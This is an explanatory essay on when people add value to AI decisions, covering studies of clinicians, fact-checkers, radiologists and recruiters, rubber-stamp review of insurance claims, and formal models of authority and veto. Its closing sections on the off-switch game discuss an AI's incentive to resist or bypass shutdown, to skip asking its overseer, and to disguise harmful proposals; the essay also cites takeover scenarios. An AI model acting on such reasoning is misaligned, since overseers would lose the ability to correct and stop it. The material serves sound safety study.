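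The size of the effect is uncertain. Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so fatigue may have contributed to their later mistakes, and nobody's health depended on their answers. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could also be chance, though the rise in missed treatments probably isn't. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. No hospital could do that with a new patient, so a real system would make more mistakes about what to defer. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed only slightly more treatments than they did without AI, so experience might solve the problem, but the study was too small to show this.

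### Counting the same evidence twice

Sometimes the person and the AI rely on the same facts. The officer reads the applicant's payslip, and the AI has already used it. If she treats the AI's estimate as an independent second opinion, she counts the payslip twice. Economists call this correlation neglect.

Suppose that among applicants of a certain kind, repayment is twice as likely as default. One applicant's payslip is 1.5 times as common among repayers as among defaulters, which makes repayment three times as likely as default, a probability of 0.75. The lender's threshold is 0.80, so an officer or an AI that has only the payslip would refuse the loan. But if the officer treats the AI's 0.75 as fresh evidence, she multiplies by 1.5 again, concludes that repayment is 4.5 times as likely as default, a probability of about 0.82, and grants the loan. Such a loan loses 2.5 on average, and neither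 the officer nor the AI would have granted it alone.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when advice like this helps or harms. They write v(H) for the value of the person's information when she uses it as well as possible, and v(A, H) for the value of her information and the AI's together. The most that the AI can add is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

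The net effect of the AI's advice on a person's decisions is v(A | H) minus what she loses by using the advice badly, so the advice makes her decisions worse when that loss is larger than v(A | H).

In their model, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If there is little overlap, AI advice helps even someone who treats the AI's information as independent of her own. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse because it adds too little new information to offset the double counting, and only a stronger AI helps. With a large overlap, it is never best for her to decide with the AI's advice, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI eventually does best alone, provided it keeps improving and people get no better at using it.

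This result is theoretical, and its prediction about automation depends on that last condition, but it helps explain why the fact-checkers could contribute something. Their unaided answers had a correlation with GPT-4o's of only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so there was little shared information to double-count. A loan officer who rereads the same file as the AI is likely to share much more of its information. She has a stronger claim to make the decision if she has also interviewed the applicant or phoned his employer.

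### Whether feedback makes people better at it

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and content-creation tasks did significantly better. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Most of the evidence on how well people and AI work together is now several years old, and perhaps people use AI badly only because they haven't had the chance to learn.

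*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies that contained those experiments. In a typical study, participants had no practice and answered about 30 questions in a single session without learning which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answers in any condition.

Berger and colleagues measured synergy as the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between the human-AI combination and the better of the two alone. A positive number means the combination did better.

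| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, so the analysis gives a 95% probability that the true figure lies within each one. The clearest result is that explanations without feedback were associated with worse performance. The +0.30 for explanations with feedback is much less certain. It comes from only 24 of the 370 measurements, and its range includes zero. The estimated difference between the two figures is 0.60 (0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no apparent difference.

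No study randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to receive none, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that suited people better. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues checked the other differences recorded in the original meta-analysis, but those checks can't rule out unrecorded differences.

People may need to see when the AI is wrong before its explanations can help them judge it. Otherwise, an explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing. Feedback alone was not enough for the fact-checkers. They learned the right answer after every statement, but in the second stage, those who decided everything with the AI's advice were still slightly less accurate than the AI.

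Berger and colleagues point out that feedback helps least when it is late or unreliable, and a lender's feedback is both. By the time a loan officer learns how a loan turned out, she may have forgotten why she granted it, and she can learn little from a single default because even sound decisions sometimes end in one. The lender could instead let officers practise on old loans and tell them the result after each file. They would learn when the AI tends to be wrong about accepted applicants, but not about the kind of people the lender has always refused.

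### Radiologists and judges at work

Professionals may use AI better than volunteers do, because they have years of training and their decisions affect real people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system before and after it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries. The AI either flags a clot or doesn't, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis.

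The radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans. In about half of the disagreements, the radiologist rejected the AI's flag, and in the rest, the radiologist found a clot that the AI had not flagged. The radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year, but only 12% by the second.

The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. The study can't show which, because it measured how often radiologists agreed with the AI, not which of them was right. Patients' death rates hardly changed after the hospital started using the AI. That is weak evidence either way, since the radiologists and the AI disagreed on only about one scan in 30, and other things at the hospital changed over the same years.

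Later scans of the same patients don't settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right. About 48 patients had a second scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged. In 54% of them, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot the second time. The first diagnosis might have been wrong, or the clot might have gone, since doctors treat clots with blood thinners. Another 26 or so patients had a second scan after a radiologist rejected the AI's flag. In eight of them, both then found a clot, which could have been there all along or formed since. Few patients had a second scan, and doctors presumably ordered one for those they were most worried about.

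Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. If they were seeing similar patients, they can't all have been giving the flags the right weight. Some of the difference is probably chance, because many radiologists read only a few of these scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also found that radiologists who looked at the AI's highlighted image more often didn't consistently accept more of its flags. Those who looked least often and those who looked most often both accepted about 81%, while a group in between accepted 91%.

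Judges vary too. If a New York court referred its uncertain bail cases to judges, some cases would go to judges who failed Rambachan and Ludwig's test, and the defendants wouldn't know whether their judge had failed it.

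## Responsibility, and people who decide in name only

A lender might want its officers to decide even if they were no more accurate than the AI, because somebody should have to answer for a decision that goes badly wrong. The IBM slide of 1979 puts this in one line. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Somebody must answer for any decision with serious consequences.
2. Only people can answer for decisions.
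3. People can answer only for what they themselves decided.
4. So a person must make every decision with serious consequences.

### Answering for a rule

Someone who answers for a decision explains it and, if it was wrong, corrects it where possible and accepts the blame or pays for the damage. Software can explain a decision but has no money or reputation to lose, and although a company can pay damages, it acts through people. So the first two premises are fairly safe.

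The third premise is much weaker. A bank's board that sets the lending threshold at 0.80 is responsible for the loans made under it, even though no director reads the individual files. Officials who license a drug are responsible for licensing it, even though they don't choose any patient's treatment.

It may even be easier to answer for a rule than for a decision on a single loan. Suppose an officer grants a loan with an estimated 0.82 chance of repayment, and the borrower defaults. She may have done nothing wrong, because about 18 in 100 such loans default even when the estimate is right. If 30 in 100 default, somebody has probably made a mistake, but people can detect it only by looking at many loans. The people who can explain and correct it are those who chose the AI, set the threshold and were supposed to check the results.

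The premise is partly true, because we can't fairly blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. Even a careful director may be unable to explain why the AI gave one applicant a score of 0.82. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises one response, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They require that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, and that its behaviour be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the results. A lender could arguably meet both requirements without an officer deciding each loan, if a named executive chose the system, knew where it was likely to fail and could switch it off.

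The accountability argument therefore shows that people must make some decisions, but these could be about which system to use and what limits to set on it.

### A right to a human decision

Some people also argue that anyone affected by a serious decision has a right to have a person make it, even if AI would be more accurate. A prisoner seeking parole may want to face someone who can imagine what prison is like, listen to him and change her mind. On this view, letting a machine decide wrongs him even if he goes free, because it treats him as a data point.

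The best reply is that most of what the prisoner wants doesn't depend on who makes the final decision. A person could hear him, give him reasons and correct errors in his file even if the AI's estimate decided whether he went free. Less accurate decisions also harm prisoners. If a parole board would wrongly keep 30 people in prison where the AI would wrongly keep 20, ten more people stay in prison so that humans can decide, and they may not think that is worth it. People can usually waive their rights, so a prisoner might choose between the board and the AI. However, the people he might harm if released also have a stake, so the choice can't be his alone.

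The claim is more convincing when a decision expresses blame. A criminal sentence expresses a community's condemnation, and a machine probably cannot condemn anyone. Refusing a loan does not express condemnation. The applicant at 0.82 can reasonably ask for reasons and for someone to correct a wrong payslip, but he has a weak case for insisting that an officer make the decision.

An officer who signs without reading the file hasn't listened to the applicant and can't explain the decision, so her signature gives him very little of what he is owed under either argument.

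### Formal and real authority

In a 1997 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. In their model, as Agrawal and colleagues describe it, a subordinate collects information and reports it to a superior. The superior can also collect information herself, but she can't pay attention to everything, so the subordinate may in effect decide the matters she hasn't looked into.

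Agrawal and colleagues replace the subordinate with a machine. The more kinds of case the overseer monitors, the worse she judges each one. Suppose a loan officer oversees an AI that handles business loans and car loans. Each month the AI misses a hidden problem in ten files of each kind. Catching one saves 30 on a business loan and 6 on a car loan. The officer catches 60% of the missed problems in business files if she reads only those, but 40% of the problems in each kind if she reads both.

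| What she reads | Saved on business loans | Saved on car loans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business files only | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Both kinds | 120 | 24 | 144 |

She does best to leave the car loans to the AI, even though reading them would improve those decisions. The AI then has real authority over the car loans, whoever signs them.

If only two business files a month had problems, she would save 48 by reading both business files and car loans and 36 by reading business files alone, so she should read both. When serious problems become more common, she does better to give up the car loans. Agrawal and colleagues prove a general version of this, so machines may gain real authority as decisions become more complex. Under certain conditions, better predictions have the same effect.

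Nobody in this model does anything wrong. The officer uses her attention as well as she can, and her judgement is, by assumption, accurate when she uses it. The lender misleads car buyers only if it tells them that an officer decided.

### Options that never reach the person

A loan officer may read every file carefully and still have little control if the AI chooses her options. Suppose the AI prepares three offers for each applicant and she picks one. If the three never include a smaller loan, she may not think of offering one.

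*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) calls this agenda control, one of three ways AI can reduce people's capacity to shape what happens. The other two are people losing their place in a decision and AI systems gaining a vote in it.

The model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and minimal if it needs every member to do so. In a loan committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, giving ten in all. If the bank replaces two of the people with AIs, only one of the ten still consists entirely of people. If it replaces a third person, the three AIs can outvote the two remaining people.

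Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They recommend doing this over years because each change may not look alarming on its own. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

A human dictator would also fit that description, so the coalition's membership matters as much as its structure. The fear that people couldn't regain control depends on further reasons from Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026): people may have lost the necessary skills, removing AI from many institutions would be costly, and the AIs in control might not give power back. These reasons are plausible, but they don't establish how likely such an outcome is. Agenda control is also hard to detect by counting votes, because if an AI selects which applications reach a committee of five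 people, those people still cast every vote.

The company that makes the AI can also narrow the options. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave language models 20 business decisions with two options each and varied the circumstances to see whether their recommendations changed. He compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which steers a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid as the trained Llama, or more so.

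Some rigidity is desirable, since a model should not recommend fraud whenever sales fall. But managers remain responsible for their decisions without knowing which recommendations the developer has made the model unlikely to give. Park concludes that the people who are accountable are no longer the people in control.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Reviewers also need time. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, handled certain claims with a system called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), which compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

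Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000. Each month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Handling 300,000 claims takes about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or about 70 doctors working full-time for two months. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary rejection could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it less expensive to pay the cheaper claims.

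Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. According to Cigna, 94% of claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically, and PxDx rejections make up less than 1% of all its claims. The company also says the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care, and that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI.

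These replies are relevant to how much harm PxDx did. But the 94% figure doesn't measure how doctors reviewed the claims they rejected, and a doctor's signature can be just as much a formality whether or not the software counts as AI.

Patients have brought a class action over PxDx. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of it proceed but dismissed the claims for denial of benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still gathering evidence in August 2026, with trial set for November 2027.

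The success rate of appeals is a poor estimate of how many rejections were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that the chair of a congressional committee had written to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and those with strong cases are presumably more likely to do so. This is another case of selective labels, because nobody reconsiders the other 95% of rejections. One patient who did appeal, himself a physician, wanted Cigna to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, and the patient won only when an outside reviewer sided with him, seven months after the test.

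People did make real decisions about these claims when they wrote the list. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that the change would lead to over 17,800 more rejected claims a year, save about $2.4 million and create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The officials who made that choice can answer for it, and they knew much more about its consequences than the doctors who later signed the letters.

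### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

An officer with plenty of time may still find it safer to agree with the AI. Suppose that if she follows a wrong recommendation she suffers blame f, and if she overrides a correct one she suffers blame B. Overriding also costs her t in paperwork. If q is the probability she gives to the AI being wrong, an officer who cares only about her own costs overrides when

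qf > t + (1 − q)B.

If she would be blamed equally for either mistake and overriding required no paperwork, she would override whenever she thought the AI was more likely wrong than right. If f is 1, B is 5 and t is 0.5, she overrides only when q is above about 0.92, so she would sign a recommendation she thought was 90% likely to be wrong.

Missing outcomes also affect which way the loan officer overrides the AI. A loan she grants against its advice may default and put her mistake on record, but a loan she refuses can't default. An officer who fears blame will therefore override mainly to refuse loans.

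Reviewers may also agree too readily even when they don't fear blame. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues faced no consequences, but wrong AI scores still misled them.

### Recruiters with good and bad AI

A better AI might make this worse by giving people less reason to check. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

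He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters could practise on the first 12 applications, with feedback. The table covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for the three AI groups are estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters.

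| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| AI recommendations followed | None to follow | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in correct decisions could easily be. Recruiters with the 75% AI also did better on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence, but that result was only borderline statistically significant.

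Dell'Acqua concludes that people may do better with a less accurate AI. In his model, a recruiter can always find the right answer if she makes an effort, but she does so only when the AI leaves her in enough doubt. A more accurate AI leaves her in doubt less often, so she misses mistakes she would have caught when checking a less accurate one. But the recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so effort didn't guarantee the right answer.

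In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws the opposite lesson, that the recruiters should have had no part in the task. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. They rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, and must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more confident in the result on time and effort.

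His reading fits the figures better, because the recruiters with the 85% AI didn't always follow its recommendations and would have been more accurate if they had. The experiment is still good evidence that people check less when they believe the AI is better, which matters most for tasks where checking helps.

### Who takes the blame

Many governments respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring human oversight. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). As Crick summarises it, Green argues that these policies often assume people can do things that evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that they may give false reassurance about flawed systems. An agency criticised for its algorithm can point to the person who reviews each decision. When something goes wrong, the blame shifts from the agency that bought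 the algorithm or the company that built it to the reviewer.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane while flying it by hand. They made mistakes, but the design of the automation had helped put them in that situation.

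Duke CE's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment* raises the opposite worry, that leaders delegate to algorithms so they can blame the vendor for a bad decision. Both can happen in the same bank, if the executive who bought the AI blames the vendor while customers blame the officer who signed.

Green's criticism applies best to rules that require a person to approve everything. It is less convincing against sending people selected cases, because doing so made fact-checking more accurate in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Without oversight rules, some agencies might give up a flawed system, but others might run it with no reviewer.

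One reply to Green is to give reviewers better conditions. A lender could show officers the whole file, have them record a view before they see the AI's, and require the same paperwork for agreeing as for disagreeing. Boudreaux tells RAND that he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he would otherwise tend to accept its answer. Such reviews take longer, so the same staff could review far fewer cases.

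Green would put responsibility on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. But when an institution is responsible, it may be that no particular person in it is held responsible. A company may also treat fines as a cost of doing business, so a named executive should answer for the system too.

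When there are hundreds of thousands of claims, nobody can review them all properly, so holding the institution responsible is more realistic than giving every reviewer better conditions. Better conditions are worth paying for when a reviewer is likely to know something the AI doesn't.

### Telling a real decision from a signature

Crick proposes three tests of whether a person's involvement is real: controllability, authority and contestability. Regulators have legal tests of their own. For the loan officer, the practical questions are roughly these:

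- Did she have the file, the options that the AI left out, and enough time to consider them?
- Could she disagree without more work or blame than agreeing would bring?
- Could the applicant get somebody to reopen the decision?
- Would she have decided differently if the AI's recommendation had been wrong?

The last question is the hardest to answer from ordinary records, but the lender can test it by planting errors. It could take old applications that contain an obvious reason to refuse, attach a recommendation to grant, and mix them in with an officer's normal work. The lender already knows these recommendations are wrong, so it doesn't have to wait two years for an outcome. It would have to cancel any decision on the planted files, and the test would overstate how often officers catch errors if the planted ones were easier to spot than real ones.

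Many organisations would look first at how often reviewers override the AI. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. One reads every file, while the other reads none and rejects 20 at random to look as if she is checking.

| | Reads every file | Reads none |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 15 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 5 | 20 |

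Both override the AI 2% of the time. A low rate may mean the officer isn't checking, or that the AI is rarely wrong. A high rate isn't proof of good checking either, as the recruiters with the 85% AI showed.

Boudreaux suggests to RAND that organisations track overrides over time. A falling override rate can be a useful warning, but it may have an innocent explanation, as it may have had for the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study. The lender could quickly tell the two loan officers apart by planting 20 errors in each one's files. The first would catch about 15 and the second almost none.

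## Keeping a human veto when the AI's aims cannot be verified

Planted errors work because the lender knows its AI is meant to predict repayment, which makes a recommendation to lend to an obvious defaulter plainly wrong. More general AI systems plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, and nobody can yet inspect one and be sure what it is working towards. People may want a veto over such a system in case its aims are wrong, even if it usually decides better than they do. But a capable system might be able to get around the veto, so it matters whether it has a reason to.

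### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stop people from switching it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, looks for a design without this problem. The AI it describes serves a person's interests but is unsure what those interests are.

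The AI is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the person allows or vetoes it. Suppose the person knows U and vetoes the action whenever U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is at least 0 and at least the plain average of U, so the AI never does worse by waiting than by switching itself off or acting at once. It does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

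Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's. An AI assistant is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the hotels she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth

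0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The extra 8 comes from the bad hotels she turns down.

This reasoning holds only if the assistant is unsure what Alice wants and treats her veto as information about it. Alice must also know better than the assistant whether she would like the hotel. Finally, the assistant must already be trying to serve her, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem.

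### A veto from someone who makes mistakes

Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. She approves only a share 1 − e of the good hotels, which were worth 18 in all, and she lets through a share e of the bad ones, which would cost 8 in all. Asking is worth

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e.

This falls below 10 when e exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. Beyond that point, an assistant that serves Alice would book without asking her.

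So Alice can be wrong almost a third of the time and still be worth asking. She has much less room for error if the assistant is more confident. In Neth's second version of the example, the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking Alice is worth 40.5 if she never errs. If she errs more than about 1.2% of the time, asking her is worse than booking outright.

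If the good possibilities add G to the average, the bad ones subtract L, and acting is better than doing nothing, the veto stops helping when e exceeds L/(G + L). The table also applies this rule to the lender, where an error means the officer is wrong about whether a borrower would repay.

| What the AI believes | Acting outright | A perfect veto | Error rate at which the veto stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
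| Hotel worth −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Hotel worth −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Loan with a 0.82 chance of repayment | 1 | 8.2 | 47% |
| Loan with a 0.99 chance of repayment | 9.5 | 9.9 | 3.9% |

A confident AI has little reason to ask, which is fine if its confidence is justified. The game was appealing because engineers wouldn't have to write down exactly what people want, but Neth objects that they now have to give the AI a sensible starting belief about it, which is presumably just as hard. An assistant that starts with a range of −10 to 90 when it should have started with −40 to 60 will stop asking Alice much too soon.

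Nobody knows e in advance either. If the assistant thinks e is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, it can use the average of 0.3, and asking is worth 10.2, barely more than booking. An assistant that follows maxmin would consider only the worst case, 0.5, value asking at 5, and book. So a rule that makes an AI cautious about ambiguity can make it less willing to ask. Observing outcomes only partly helps the assistant estimate e, because Alice never stays in the hotels she turned down.

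It also matters which mistakes she makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and give the probability that the person allows the action as

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, Alice would turn down a hotel worth 1 almost half the time, but a hotel worth 30 only about 5% of the time. Over the whole range from −40 to 60 she would be wrong about 14% of the time, and asking her would be worth about 16.5. If the same 14% fell evenly on all hotels, asking would be worth only 14.4.

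That assumption suits choices about hotels better than large, unfamiliar decisions, where people may be most confused when the stakes are highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption and allows any belief and any pattern of human error. The AI's choice then depends on five statistics, which someone still has to estimate.

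### Obeying one order after another

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a person who gives a robot a series of orders. If the robot always obeys, it repeats every mistake the person makes. It does better on average if it infers what the person wants from all the orders so far and acts on its best estimate, unless the person never makes mistakes. In the long run, a robot that does this obeys only the orders that are right.

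The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the person might care about. In simulations where the model left out some of those things, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant things, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Suppose a lender's AI has no data on factory closures. If an officer keeps giving extra time to borrowers in a town whose factory has shut, the AI will treat her decisions as mistakes even though she has a good reason for them.

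Milli and colleagues propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks how often its own model, given each order by itself, would have led it to do the same. If the model would not nearly always have done so, it is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. A lender could run this test without waiting two years for outcomes, but the test would miss gaps in the model that didn't make any of those ten orders look strange. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but to err towards obedience for now.

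### Whether the AI would listen

An AI that treats its goal as settled has no use for the information in a veto. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a human override is only an obstacle to such an AI, whatever its goal. The paper concedes that an override can be useful to an AI that is uncertain about its goal, and calls this the strongest reply to its argument.

Engineers can't just make the AI as unsure as possible, because an assistant with no idea what Alice likes can't pick a hotel worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the more options an AI has, the more value it loses when designers give it a stronger incentive to wait. The AI also has less reason to ask Alice as it gets better at predicting her answers.

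The assistant may not need Alice's answer to learn what she wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats human behaviour in general as the AI's ultimate source of information about preferences. A veto is only one example of that behaviour, and the assistant could also study Alice's past trips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

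As Neth points out, an AI may value someone's information without wanting to let that person decide. Suppose Alice is wrong 2% of the time in the second hotel example. Asking her and doing as she says is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then doing whatever looks best is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whichever answer she gave.

Neth also doubts that every AI would value the information. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, if she maximises expected payoff and is certain to update her beliefs correctly. Exact updating takes more computation than any realistic machine can do, so an AI could hardly be certain of updating correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case might also avoid evidence that could mislead it. These are only possibilities, and Neth accepts that nothing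 in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to these decision rules.

Neth would want an argument that AIs are very likely to maximise expected utility, to be certain of updating correctly and to have perfect access to our preferences. That is a very high standard. A lender, for example, would be happy with an AI that asked 99 times out of 100. Neth replies that one failure could be permanent, and he borrows another example from Russell, a plan that stops climate change but also turns the sky orange for ever.

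### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the hotel example, Alice knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI has obtained a program for deleting them. The computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the program works on only one of them. All four combinations of computer and program are equally likely.

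| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

The person knows which system the computer has, and the AI knows which program it has. If the AI always asks, the person does best to approve only on the new system, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the person knows that the AI has the new program whenever it asks. The person still approves only on the new system, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes leaves the person out, even though the AI has exactly the same interests as the person and the person never makes a mistake.

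The obvious remedy is for the AI to tell the person which program it has, so that the person can make every decision and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the AI can pass on everything it has observed. When it can pass on only part, letting it communicate more or giving the person more information can make it ask less often. Reporting one fact about a program is easy, but an AI that has spent the night reading ten thousand documents can't tell the person everything it found, so it has to choose what to leave out.

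### An AI with the wrong aims

The off-switch game leaves out the case that worries people most, in which the AI's programmers have made an error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers this case for an AI of the same general design. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the game.) In its example, there is a 10% chance that a plus or minus sign is reversed in the AI's version of what the person values. Half the time, a reversed sign makes the AI take an action that loses the person 50, whatever the person tells it. The average loss is 2.5, and since nobody can ever gain more than 2, the person would be better off without the AI.

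Adding a shutdown order doesn't help if the AI decides whether to follow it, because a faulty AI judges the order by its faulty aims and carries on. Carey then supposes that the engineers hard-code the shutdown, so that the AI stops when told to, regardless of its calculations. The person can order the safe action, which is worth 1, and shut the AI down if it does anything else. The result is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the AI is sound and 0 in the other 10%, for an average of 0.9. The loss returns if the AI can find a way to bypass the shutdown.

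If an AI has good aims, a veto it chooses to respect can improve its decisions, but to protect against an AI with the wrong aims, the veto must work whether or not the AI agrees.

Such a veto can be worth keeping even when the AI calculates that it isn't. In the second hotel example, suppose Alice is wrong 5% of the time. The assistant then calculates that asking her is worth 38.45, which is 1.55 less than the 40 from booking without asking. But suppose also that one assistant in 100 has the wrong aims and makes bookings worth −500 to her, and that she would catch 95% of these. Without a veto she averages 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 500 = 34.6, and with one she averages about 37.8. She would still do better with the veto if only one assistant in 300 were faulty. The assistant's calculation leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the assistant is trying to serve her.

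The veto's value depends heavily on that 95%. A faulty AI that can anticipate the veto might make harmful proposals look ordinary, and if Alice caught none of them, the veto would have drawbacks but no benefit. A spending limit would protect her even if she noticed nothing.

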